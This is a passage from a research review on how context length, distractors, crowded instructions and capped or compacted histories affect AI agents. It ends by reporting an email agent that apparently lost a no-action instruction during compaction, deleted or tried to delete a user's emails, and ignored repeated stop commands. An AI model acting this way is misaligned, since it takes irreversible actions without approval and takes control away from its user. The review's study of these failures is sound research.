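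A long context also makes information harder for a model to find when that information shares no words with the question. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a test of this, NoLiMa, in which GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short inputs to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. The models tested are now old, and newer long-context studies mostly vary length together with distractors or the information's position, so the effect of length alone on current frontier models is uncertain.

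### Distractors

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, varied the filler while keeping the context length fixed. Each context had one passage with the answer. The filler mixed harmless text with hard distractors, which are passages on the same topic that don't contain the answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3-Next 80B on four sets of questions at 128,000 tokens. Accuracy dropped steeply as hard distractors rose from none to 10% of the filler, and only slightly from there to 100%.

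The dilution formula predicts this shape. In an example from the paper, the relevant document has an attention score of 9, hard distractors have 8 and harmless documents have 1. With 100 documents besides the relevant one, the shares are:

| Hard distractors among the 100 | Relevant document's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 50 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |

The first ten hard distractors accounted for about 80% of the total fall in attention. Accuracy followed a similar but less steep curve. In one test, the first tenth of hard distractors caused 58% of Qwen2.5 7B's total loss in accuracy, when they would have caused 10% if every distractor had done equal harm.

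A distractor's format can matter more than its subject. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) compared four kinds of distractor at a fixed length. All the models lost the most accuracy when the distractors had the same format as the right record. Distractors with nearly the same name did little harm to the two frontier models, a Claude model and GPT-4.1, which answered correctly 100% and 98.3% of the time.

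Even one irrelevant sentence can make a language model less likely to answer correctly. For example, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report in *The Intrusion Pathway* that putting a sentence about computers before "The capital of Germany is" lowered a model's score for "Berlin" by 2.3. That would cut the odds of that answer tenfold if the scores of other words stayed the same. In tests on five open models, they traced part of the lost accuracy to about ten attention heads per model, roughly 1% of its heads. These heads shifted some of their attention from the question to the irrelevant sentence, so they passed on less of the information that supported the right answer. Stopping them from attending to the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks. When the added text was helpful, the same change kept most of its benefit.

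The score for the right answer barely recovered when Kukreja and colleagues blocked the final token's attention to the irrelevant sentence in all the heads of the model's middle layers. It recovered by 41 to 90% when they instead replaced those heads' outputs with what they would have been without the sentence. The sentence had evidently already influenced other parts of the model. This is a reason to remove irrelevant text before the model reads it rather than rely on the model to ignore it.

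*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on 11 sets of problems, adding one distractor to each problem. The average score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with a random document, 62.5 with an unrelated chat history and 48.0 with a misleading passage written for the problem. The misleading passages lowered the model's score only slightly in competition maths, from 87.7 to 83.2, but cut it from 84.0 to 33.0 on one set of questions that require information from several documents.

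Lee and colleagues also gave the models tools such as document search and a calculator. The tools improved the models' performance on the clean problems but worsened it on those with distractors. Lee and colleagues attribute the decline to agents trusting what tools return and carrying early mistakes into later steps.

Training can reduce the harm from distractors. When given misleading passages, the small model Qwen3-4B had an average score of 24.6. Telling it to watch out for irrelevant material raised the score only to 25.0, while reinforcement learning on noisy problems raised it to 31.5. Adding a reward for picking out the useful information raised it to 33.4.

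### Position in the context

Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models use information best when it is at the very beginning or end of the context and worst when it is in the middle, an effect they named "lost in the middle". *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues that the effect comes from the structure of transformers. In this account, the middle is weak before training starts and became weaker relative to the end over the first 100 training steps. That is a tiny part of training, so later training might still remove the weakness.

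Some 2026 models still have this weakness in a severe form. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested nine models on 50 school maths problems, each placed in the middle or at the end of 8,000 tokens of filler. With the problem in the middle, a Qwen model solved 4%, MiMo-v2-Flash 22% and Kimi K2.5 40%. Stating the problem twice in the middle left the Qwen model at 4% but raised MiMo-v2-Flash to 70% and Kimi K2.5 to 92%.

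Adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models within 4 points of the accuracy they had when the problem appeared only at the end. The remedy was less reliable at 64,000 tokens. Of the four models with a measurable drop at that length, two recovered fully and the other two were still 10 and 12 points short. The filler contained solutions that may have acted as distractors, so the drops may not be due to position alone.

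Position and distractors also interact. In *NanoKnow* (2026), a small model benefited from having the answer near the question only if no distractor came between them. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews work showing that the effect of position differs between models and tasks. The effect can be marginal in practical search systems, where distracting passages are as likely as useful ones to appear in the favoured positions.

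### Many instructions at once

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 given words. When the list had 500 words, the best model included only 68% of them. Kutomanov summarises three patterns of decline: reasoning models such as o3 were almost perfect up to a threshold and then fell quickly, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, and GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early.

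Frontier models have since become much better at this task. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a post by Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI agents, describes a rerun in May 2026. The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the list. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words at most list lengths up to 5,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at around 750. Some failures at the longest lists were new. GPT-5.5 sometimes declined to finish the report, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its output allowance on reasoning. The rerun was informal, and Arize notes that it tested only whether models included named items.

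The same models fail with far fewer instructions when the instructions are harder. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models between 1 and 12 requirements for a short text, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs, and used a program to check each one. GPT-5.5 did best, but with seven requirements it met all of them less than half the time.

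Crowding explains only part of this result. A model that met each requirement 90% of the time, regardless of what else it had to do, would meet all seven only 48% of the time (0.9⁷) if failures were independent. Vasileva found that they nearly were, so this multiplication accounts for much of the drop.

The models also met each requirement less often as the number of requirements grew. On average they met a lone requirement 72% of the time, and each further requirement multiplied that rate by 0.922, so it fell to about 41% with eight. The fitted multiplier ranged from 0.721 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 0.977 for Claude Opus 4.7. By these curves, going from one requirement to eight would reduce DeepSeek's success rate to a tenth of its original value and Claude's to 85%. Crowding had twice the effect on requirements about structure, such as the number of sentences, as on those about single words.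 A model meets a requirement about a word once it has written the word, but a sentence count depends on the whole text.

Planning the text beforehand made no difference. Letting the model correct its work, or taking the best of five attempts, allowed it to handle only one or two more requirements.

To keep difficulty constant, Kutomanov made every instruction a rule to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini could follow about 37 or 38 such rules while making 95% of its replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could follow only 18 or 19.

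Models also make more errors when they have to track many changing facts. In a study by Wang and Sun that Kutomanov reviews, models read a stream of updates to named items and had to give each item's latest value. With the length fixed, Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two items but was right less than 5% of the time with 46. Walker's Design-World agents made a similar mistake when they retrieved an outdated belief that a green rug was still available.

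A model can also do worse on two tasks when it has to do both at once. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Mittal in which models had to solve a problem while following formatting rules. One model's accuracy in school maths fell from 93% to 27% when it also had to follow a formatting rule. Repeating the formatting instructions at the end of the prompt often brought compliance back to 90% or more.

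### Showing the model less

Since more text can do harm in these ways, designers often select what a model sees before it decides. Du and colleagues had the model do this itself, by first copying out the relevant information and then solving the problem from the copy alone. On school maths with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised the small Mistral model's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. On questions about a collection of documents, GPT-4o gained 4 points at 32,000 tokens and 2.2 at 128,000, but it gained nothing at 128,000 on an easier set of questions.

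A filter that removes only some of the hard distractors may help little. In the earlier example with ten hard distractors among 100 documents, the relevant document gets 21% of the attention. Removing five of the distractors raises that to 35%, removing nine to 72%, and removing all ten to 97%. Similarly, in experiments by Gao and colleagues, removing hard distractors gave a substantial gain only when almost none were left. Most of the benefit from filtering came from making the context shorter.

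An agent's context usually includes a description of every tool it may call. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a case from Anthropic in which the descriptions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), a model's accuracy at picking the right tool fell from 92.4% when it was shown 15 tools to 78.2% when it was shown 640. Accuracy was higher with every method that searched the 640 tools first and showed the model only a shortlist.

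A shortlist helps only if it contains what the agent needs. Suppose the agent always fails when the right tool is missing, and the shortlist includes that tool a fraction *r* of the time. The shortlist is then better when

*r* > accuracy with everything / accuracy with a shortlist that contains the right tool

With the figures above, *r* must exceed 78.2 / 92.4, or about 85%. The true threshold is probably higher, because a good search fills the shortlist with similar tools that are easy to confuse. If crowding lowers a model's accuracy only from 95% to 93%, the shortlist would have to include the right tool 98% of the time. As models get better at handling crowded contexts, filtering becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone, although it still saves money.

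Results with recent models are mixed, as this predicts. *TRACER* (2026) describes a system that chooses which tools to show an agent at each step, based on what the agent has done so far. On its main test, three of four models chose tools more accurately when shown 5 tools instead of the full list of 128. GPT-5.4 gained 4.7 points, while Grok-4 did about equally well either way. On a set of banking tasks, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 did better with the full list, by 3.4 and 2.1 points over the closest version of the system. These figures measure tool choice at each step, not how many whole tasks the agent would complete.

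*Eta Given Delta* (2026) tested how removing particular tools affected agents that diagnosed software faults. Removing a chat archive and a project tracker did not significantly change accuracy. Removing the tool for reading system logs noticeably lowered accuracy for both GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the logs were the main source of evidence.

Crude rules for cutting text can do just as much harm. Some designers delete the middle of a long context because models use it poorly, but *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that this removes the answer whenever the answer is in the middle. Du and colleagues found that weaker models did worse on realistic collections of documents when they had to copy out the relevant information first, because they often failed to find it. Under a context cap, the agent must also judge what it will need in later steps.

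Designers can also give a model one task at a time. *AGENTIF* (2025) recommends this after testing models on real agent instructions, which averaged 1,723 words and about 12 requirements. Even the best model followed all the requirements in fewer than 30% of cases. The recommendation is plausible because models do much better with a single requirement, but *AGENTIF* presents it as an idea to explore, not a tested remedy. Splitting a task works only when its parts can be done separately. An agent can fix one bug and then another, but if it has to cover a list of points within a length limit, meeting the second requirement may undo the first. An agent given a narrow task may also fail to mention a danger that nobody asked it about.

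## Capping an agent's working context

Removing irrelevant text before a single decision is fairly simple, but an agent's history keeps growing as it works. Under a context cap, the harness has to shorten that history repeatedly, often before anyone knows what later steps will need. The cap's effect therefore depends on how the harness shortens the history as well as on the number of tokens allowed.

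### Methods for managing the history

Designers choose among five main methods:

- They can keep everything. The harness adds every action and result to one conversation until the task ends or the model's window is full.
- They can drop old material. The harness shows the model only the most recent part of the history, sometimes with the original instructions in front.
- They can retrieve material on demand. The harness stores the history or documents outside the context. A search program then picks passages that resemble the current question, or the agent runs its own searches.
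- They can compact at a threshold, as in the coding experiment described at the start. The harness then opens a new conversation containing only the instructions, the task and the model's brief.
- They can compact after every action. The model reads the task and the current brief, takes one action, sees the result and updates the brief. The harness then discards everything else.

The threshold has to be below the cap so that the model has room to write the brief. In the experiments by Belcak and colleagues, the harness ended the conversation if the model ran past the cap before finishing its brief.

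Under their instructions for coding agents, the brief was to include the objective, the facts established so far, the changes made, the checks run, the approaches that failed, and the remaining plan with the next command. Compaction removed the agent's record of its work but left its files unchanged.

### Long tasks with two leading models

The coding experiment was part of a larger study in which Belcak and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on six sets of long tasks, with and without compaction at a threshold. The three software sets were SWE-bench Verified, a similar set covering nine programming languages (SWE-bench Multilingual), and command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench 2.1). The other three were questions that require facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles (FRAMES), long conversations in which the agent uses tools (BFCLv3), and customer service with a simulated customer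 (τ²-bench).

The caps were 48,000, 32,000, 24,000 and 16,000 tokens on the first four sets in the table. They were 24,000, 16,000 and 12,000 on BFCLv3, and 16,000, 12,000 and 8,000 on τ²-bench. At the smallest cap, compaction started at 6,000 tokens. The table gives success rates with the full history and the range across the caps.

| Tasks | Number | Opus 4.5, full history | Opus 4.5, capped | GPT-5.6 Sol, full history | GPT-5.6 Sol, capped |
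|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 70.0% | 68.8–74.8% | 84.4% | 84.6–88.8% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 66.3% | 64.3–68.0% | 79.3% | 77.7–80.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 47.2% | 48.3–52.8% | 87.6% | 85.4–88.8% |
| FRAMES | 824 | 81.0% | 77.3–79.7% | 90.2% | 86.9–88.7% |
| BFCLv3 | 200 | 62.0% | 61.5–64.0% | 39.5% | 39.0–39.5% |
| τ²-bench | 184 | 79.3% | 78.2–79.3% | 73.9% | 73.9–77.2% |

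Each model was tested on 22 combinations of task set and cap. Compared with the full history, Opus 4.5's accuracy changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 points, averaging +0.7. It rose in 11 combinations, fell in 10 and stayed the same in one. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy changed by between −3.3 and +4.4 points, averaging −0.4. It rose in 8 combinations, fell in 12 and stayed the same in two. These results are good evidence that the caps did little harm to the two models' accuracy, but they don't show that caps generally improve decisions. Like the coding result, they are no evidence about robustness.

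### Choosing the best of several caps

The largest gains in the study are hard to interpret because each one comes from the best of several caps. Belcak and colleagues report one accuracy figure for each setting, without repeated runs or confidence intervals. If four caps all had the same true success rate, the best of four independent runs would still score about one standard deviation above that rate on average.

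On Terminal-Bench, the standard deviation of a model's score between runs is about 5.3 points if it solves half of the 89 tasks. Opus 4.5's best gain there was 5.6 points, or five tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the standard deviation is about 2 points, so picking the best cap could explain roughly 2 of the 4.8 points that Opus 4.5 gained. These are upper estimates because they treat every task as equally uncertain. A real model solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so its total score varies less between runs.

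Using the same rule for every set of tasks avoids selecting only the best results. With the loosest cap on each set, the average change was +1.6 points for Opus 4.5 and +0.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With the tightest cap, it was −0.6 and −1.1, respectively. Loose caps may help slightly and tight ones may hurt slightly, but the differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

The loosest caps also changed very little in many runs. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 22 more tasks with a cap of 48,000 tokens than with its full history. But it compacted only 0.4 times per task on average, so fewer than half of its runs compacted, and any improvement caused by the cap must have come from those runs. The median run's longest context was also slightly longer with the cap (22,000 tokens) than without it (18,000). Much of the gain is therefore probably due to chance.

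### One action per context

Belcak and colleagues also tested the most extreme of the five methods, compaction after every action, on two of the software sets. The last two columns of the table give the median length of the longest context in a run.

| Model and tasks | Full history | Best cap | One action per context | Longest context, full history | Longest context, one action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
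| Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 74.8% | 70.2% | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench | 47.2% | 52.8% | 51.8% | 27,000 | 9,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4% | 88.8% | 82.4% | 18,000 | 7,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 87.6% | 88.8% | 84.3% | 17,000 | 8,000 |

GPT-5.6 Sol lost 2.0 points (ten tasks) on SWE-bench Verified and 3.3 points (three tasks) on Terminal-Bench. Opus 4.5 scored about the same on SWE-bench Verified and gained 4.6 points on Terminal-Bench. If we treat the runs as independent samples, the standard errors of GPT-5.6 Sol's losses are about 2.4 and 5.2 points respectively, so either loss could be due to chance.

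The single-action results are better evidence that short contexts do little harm than the results from the best-performing caps, because the researchers report only one version of the single-action method. No run with a single action per context went above 37,000 tokens, compared with maximums of 130,000 to 200,000 for full histories. The agents worked strikingly well, given that neither model kept any of its earlier conversation except what it had put in the brief.

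Belcak and colleagues propose training models specifically to work this way, carrying a written description of the situation from one action to the next. They call these semantic state space models but did not train one. They also do not report the method's cost in their tests, although rewriting the description after every action requires extra output.

### What a shorter context saves

To generate text efficiently, a server stores data about every token in the context. Longer contexts take up more of its memory, so it can handle fewer requests at once. Belcak and colleagues measured the 3.6- to 7-fold difference in cost mentioned earlier by running three openly available models on 8 or 16 Nvidia H100 processors, at a rental price of $3.85 per processor-hour.

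They used these measurements to estimate what Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol might cost if their makers charged less for short contexts. Based on the average of the three models, they assumed that the price would be 20% of the list price at 16,000 tokens and would rise in a straight line to the full list price at a reference window:

estimated price = list price × [0.2 + 0.8 × (cap − 16,000) / (reference window − 16,000)]

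The reference window is 200,000 tokens for Opus 4.5 and 272,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and caps below 16,000 tokens have the same price as a cap of 16,000. On this basis, Opus 4.5 would have cost 2.2 to 8.8 times as much to run on the long tasks with the full history as with a cap, and GPT-5.6 Sol would have cost 2.4 to 5.0 times as much.

Customers would not have saved this much at the prices they actually pay. Providers already charge only a tenth of the normal input price for text that the model processed in an earlier call, which makes it cheap to keep resending a long history. Compaction replaces part of that history with a new brief, and output tokens are the most expensive kind. These are the costs for GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Verified at list prices:

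| Type of token | Full history | Cap of 16,000 |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $65.60 | $78.80 |
| Repeated input | $40.08 | $18.32 |
| Output | $62.00 | $106.00 |
| Total | $167.68 | $203.12 |

The cap saved $22 on repeated input but added $57 in new input and output. Belcak and colleagues estimate the cost of the capped run at $40.62, exactly a fifth of $203.12, so the saving depends entirely on the assumed discount. At list prices, GPT-5.6 Sol cost more with a cap in 21 of the 22 combinations, while Opus 4.5 cost less with a cap in 15 and more in 7.

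The estimated savings are probably too high even for a provider that passed on its own costs. The formula charges every full-history run as if it needed the whole reference window, but the median run of Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified reached only 32,000 tokens. In the server measurements, by contrast, request lengths were spread evenly up to the limit, so the average request was about half as long as the window.

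People who run models on their own machines benefit from shorter contexts even if prices don't change. Belcak and colleagues found that, on a small desktop system, several models took about twice as long to generate a token at the longest contexts as at the shortest.

### Long documents and reading tools

The largest improvements in the study came from seven tests on long documents. The baseline answered with the whole text in its context. The capped agent had the text in files, which it could read with the command described earlier or search by word, and it could compact its context if it filled up. The cap in the table is 16,000 tokens, except in Needle in a Haystack, where it is 48,000.

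| Test | Opus 4.5, whole text | Opus 4.5, tools and cap | GPT-5.6 Sol, whole text | GPT-5.6 Sol, tools and cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 68.0% | 67.6% | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| LOONG | 70.1% | 79.3% | 79.3% | 82.7% |
| AA-LCR | 65.0% | 84.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% |
| Needle in a Haystack | 60.0% | 100% | 80.0% | 100% |
| RULER | 62.5% | 95.7% | 65.5% | 96.4% |
| Counting-Stars | 98.5% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
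| BABILong | 67.1% | 92.0% | 70.7% | 94.0% |

These gains can't be credited to the cap, because only the capped agent had the tools. In Needle in a Haystack, the task is to find a fact planted in a long, unrelated text, which a word search can often do directly. Neither model compacted its context in that test or in Counting-Stars. Belcak and colleagues attribute most of the reduction in context on BABILong to selective reading.

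The capped agents also had more opportunity to reason. On LOONG, whose 1,600 questions require comparing several reports, legal cases or academic papers, the models wrote fewer than 200 tokens per question when given the whole text. With tools and a 16,000-token context cap, Opus 4.5 wrote about 4,200 tokens per question and GPT-5.6 Sol about 8,600.

Some of the documents were also too long for the baseline. RULER's were 256,000 and 500,000 tokens long, while Opus 4.5 can read at most 200,000 at once. Searching a file lets the agent work with documents too long to read at once.

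A fairer test would give both agents the tools and change only the cap. Belcak and colleagues came close to this on LOONG, where they kept the tools the same and tried caps of 48,000, 32,000 and 16,000 tokens. Opus 4.5 scored 79.8%, 80.2% and 79.3% respectively, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.6%, 84.0% and 82.7%. Tightening the cap made little difference to Opus 4.5 and may have slightly hurt GPT-5.6 Sol.

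### More memory and worse results in Vending-Bench

The idea that an agent might do better with less history was already around in early 2025. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine business. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to order products by email, stock the machine and set prices. The harness showed the model only the last 30,000 tokens of history, but the agent could save and look up notes outside its context.

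Backlund and Petersson also tried windows of 10,000 and 60,000 tokens with GPT-4o mini, a small model of the time. Agents with larger windows did worse. The agents used their note-taking tools about equally with every window size, so those with smaller windows did not compensate by keeping more notes.

The comparison includes only five runs for each window size, too few to establish much, and Backlund and Petersson published the results only as graphs. Results also varied widely between runs. With the standard window of 30,000 tokens, two of the five GPT-4o mini agents increased their wealth, while the other three failed early without selling much.

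Backlund and Petersson doubted that long contexts alone caused the failures. Across nine models, the day the context window filled correlated only weakly with the day sales stopped (0.17). Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window was full. Agents often went wrong by assuming an order had arrived on its expected date, trying to stock the products too early, and treating the resulting error as a crisis. One agent declared the business closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI.

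Andon Labs, which created the test, later released a harder version. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, the new version lasts a full simulated year and includes dishonest or difficult suppliers. Its headline score, an average of five runs per model, compares models with one another, so it can't show whether a smaller window still helps.

### Stronger and weaker models

Weaker models could either gain or lose more from a cap. They tend to use long contexts poorly, so they have more to gain from a shorter one, but they may also write poor briefs or waste the room they have. In the tests by Belcak and colleagues on five openly available models, the costs were usually larger at tight caps. These are the success rates on SWE-bench Verified:

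| Model | Full history | Cap of 48,000 | Cap of 32,000 | Cap of 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 72.6% | 73.0% | 73.2% | 67.8% |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 70.0% | 66.8% | 64.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 68.6% | 69.4% | 68.2% | 65.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65.2% | 65.0% | 65.8% | 58.0% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 53.0% | 49.2% | 40.4% | 3.6% |

A model's score with its full history does not predict how much it loses under a cap. Step 3.7 Flash and Opus 4.5 both solved 70.0% of the tasks with their full histories. With a 16,000-token cap, Step 3.7 Flash lost 13.4 points and Opus 4.5 lost 1.2. Qwen 3.6 27B, which started slightly lower than both, lost only 3.6. The researchers ran compressed versions of the open models that fit on a desktop machine, so the full versions might lose less.

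Belcak and colleagues attribute most of Qwen 3 Coder Next's collapse to its long-winded way of working, which left too little room for progress between compactions. On Terminal-Bench, the same model did slightly better with a cap of 16,000 tokens than with its full history (30.3% against 29.2%). A cap that badly hurts a model on one kind of task may therefore be harmless on another.

### Learning what to keep

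A brief also has to contain the right information. Belcak and colleagues found that ordinary summaries worked poorly because they tended to give every fact equal weight and overemphasize whatever the history repeated. The best briefs kept what the next steps would need: the task almost word for word, the agent's current activity and intentions, the plan, the conditions for finishing, and pointers to useful files. Belcak and colleagues give no figures for this comparison, but an experiment that trained models to compact context supports the general point.

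In *ContextBudget*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to manage its own history while searching for answers. When a search result comes back, the harness first shows the agent only the result's length and how much room is left in its context. The agent then keeps its whole history, merges selected parts of it into a summary, or merges all of it. The harness adds the result only after this step.

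In training, the agent earned a reward for correct answers only if it had stayed within its limit throughout. Wu and colleagues lowered the limit in five stages, from 8,192 tokens to 4,096. They trained the agent on pairs of questions and tested it on bundles of up to 32, which it had to answer in a single run. The score is the sum of the partial credit for each answer, so the maximum for 16 questions is 16. The table gives scores on bundles of 16 for agents built on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model.

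| Method | 16,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything (Search-R1) | 1.64 | 1.61 | 0.60 |
| Compacts when the context is full | 2.45 | 2.63 | unclear |
| Compacts every turn (MEM1) | 2.39 | 2.39 | 2.39 |
| Trained to decide when to compact | 4.11 | 4.01 | 3.80 |

Wu and colleagues' figures for compacting when full appear to be in the wrong order at 4,000 tokens, since the score on two questions more than doubles when the limit is halved. They also give two scores for Search-R1 at 8,000 tokens, 1.61 and 2.50. The trained agent beats both, but its exact advantage is uncertain.

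When the limit fell from 16,000 to 4,000 tokens, Search-R1's score on 16 questions dropped by 63% and the trained agent's by 8%. MEM1's scores did not change because its context never came near the limit, with its longest context averaging about 1,400 tokens even on 32 questions. It stayed under the tightest limit by discarding a lot of information, which it also did when it had plenty of room.

On the hardest task, which had 32 questions, the trained agent's score fell from 3.25 with a limit of 16,000 tokens to 2.94 at 8,000 and 2.06 at 4,000. Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe its performance as almost unaffected by the smaller limits. They call the method robust, meaning that its performance stays steady as the limit shrinks. They did not test it with distractors or attacks.

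Giving the agent choices about compaction helped only after suitable training. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, an untrained agent with the same choices scored 1.18 on 16 questions, compared with 4.01 for the trained one. With a larger model, Qwen3 30B, the untrained agent scored 0.10 on 8 questions, while an agent that kept everything scored 2.08. An agent trained at a constant limit of 8,000 tokens scored only 1.39 on 16 questions. It almost stopped compacting after about 100 training steps, apparently because the pairs of questions it trained on fit within the limit.

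The trained version of Qwen3 30B also did slightly better on BrowseComp-Plus, a difficult web research test, than an untrained model with 235 billion parameters and 16 times as much context (14.7% against 13.6%). The training also taught the smaller model to search, so this result does not show that the smaller context helped. When Wu and colleagues cut the 235-billion-parameter model's context from 128,000 to 8,000 tokens, its score on the same test fell to 11.8%. Its score on 32 questions fell from 1.41 to 0.37.

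### Tasks that need old details

Dropping old text works well when recent text contains everything the agent needs, and badly otherwise. *BUDGETBENCH* (Rao and Jaggi, 2026) compares ways of choosing what a model reads under a fixed limit. Its tests use single questions about long texts or past conversations, so they show the effect of losing information more directly than tests of whole agents do.

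Qwen3 30B was given 50 questions from LongBench v2 whose texts fit in 32,000 tokens. It answered 53% correctly with the whole text. When the harness kept only the newest 8,000 tokens, accuracy fell to 33%, a loss of 20 points with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 34. When the harness instead retrieved 8,000 tokens of passages related to the question, accuracy was 46%. The interval for the difference from full-text accuracy runs from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 2, so it is unclear whether retrieval reduced accuracy.

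The same comparison with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, showed no clear difference between the methods. The model scored between 24% and 34% on four-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. It had little accuracy to lose, so the result is not evidence that the limits are harmless.

Rao and Jaggi also tested GPT-4o mini on 500 questions about earlier conversations, from a set called LongMemEval:

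| What the model reads | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newest text | 38.0% | 57.0% | 65.0% |
| Passages found by a search | 64.6% | 68.6% | 68.6% |

The model did about as well with 2,000 tokens selected by a good search as with the most recent 8,000. The search was easier than it would be in practice, because this version of the test focuses on the conversations that contain the evidence.

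In a test with 30 made-up questions, the harm from dropping old text depended on the type of question. A small model that saw only the newest text, with a limit of about 1,000 tokens, correctly answered none of the questions about a single earlier fact or the timing of events. It correctly answered every question about a fact that had changed, because the right answer was the latest value. Each category had only six questions, but the pattern is what one would expect.

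Rao and Jaggi present their work as a pilot and warn against relying on several of its results. Their coding score measures how closely a proposed change resembles the correct one, without checking that the change works. Their early tests counted tokens with the wrong program, and a recount would put 65 of one method's 89 prompts over the 16,000-token limit. On LongMemEval, GPT-4o mini scored 97.9% with complete histories under a 2,000-token limit, but only 48 of the 500 histories were short enough to include.

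The need for old details may also explain why FRAMES was the only set where Belcak and colleagues found a loss at every cap for both models. Opus 4.5 lost 1.3 to 3.7 points and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 1.5 to 3.3. The standard errors were about 1.9 and 1.5 points, so most of these losses could individually be chance, but a real loss is more likely because the two models agree. A FRAMES agent has to combine facts from several articles, so it can go wrong if its brief leaves one out. A coding agent, by contrast, can often see the current state of its work by opening the files.

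Belcak and colleagues suggest that a harness could keep the full history outside the context and let the agent search it. They didn't test this on their long tasks, and having the material available may not be enough, because an agent has to realise that a detail is missing before it can look it up. The FRAMES agents could reopen any article they had read, and they still lost accuracy.

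## What a limited agent forgets or leaves out

An agent can complete its task and still do harm that its success rate doesn't show. It may delete emails that its user told it to leave alone, because the harness dropped the instruction when it compacted the agent's history. Or it may describe a lump on a lung scan, as asked, without mentioning that the lung has collapsed.

### What a fixed-size summary must lose

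Belcak and colleagues describe a task that an agent relying on compaction must eventually fail. The agent has a tool that tosses a coin and reports the result, and its brief has a maximum length. After enough tosses, the brief can't hold every result, so the agent will at some point need one that is missing.

A series of *N* tosses can turn out in 2^*N* ways, and a brief that records every toss would need a different wording for each of those outcomes. With a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens, each token can carry at most 17 bits, so a brief of 1,000 tokens can record at most 17,000 tosses. A model writing ordinary sentences could record far fewer.

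Belcak and colleagues respond by proposing a full record, kept outside the context, that the agent can search. The agent can then find the 40th toss by looking it up in a long document, a kind of task their agents did well.

The reply works for coin tosses because an agent asked about the 40th toss knows what to look for. But suppose a user says early on that the agent must not delete anything without approval, and the brief omits this. If the user's next message is "keep going" and the job appears to be clearing out old email, nothing prompts the agent to search the record for the forgotten prohibition.

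Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that compaction can lose a user's preferences. Their success rates are weak evidence about rules that a user adds later, because compaction could not remove rules in the original task or the system instructions (the designer's standing instructions to the model).

### An email agent that stopped waiting

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, described losing control of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that was running on her own computer and sorting her email. According to her posts, which Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the agent had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the agent lost the instruction at that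 point. She told it to stop three times in three minutes, but it carried on, and she ran to the computer to shut it down.

Yue's account is the only evidence for the cause. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find, but didn't know whether she had missed one. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages. The reports also differ on the damage. Goldman wrote that the agents deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that an agent attempted to delete emails.

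In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on the incident. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and had tools for listing, reading and deleting emails. They asked it to suggest deletions but not to delete anything until told to. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it with the same prompt that OpenClaw uses, then sent a message such as "continue" that didn't authorise any deletion.

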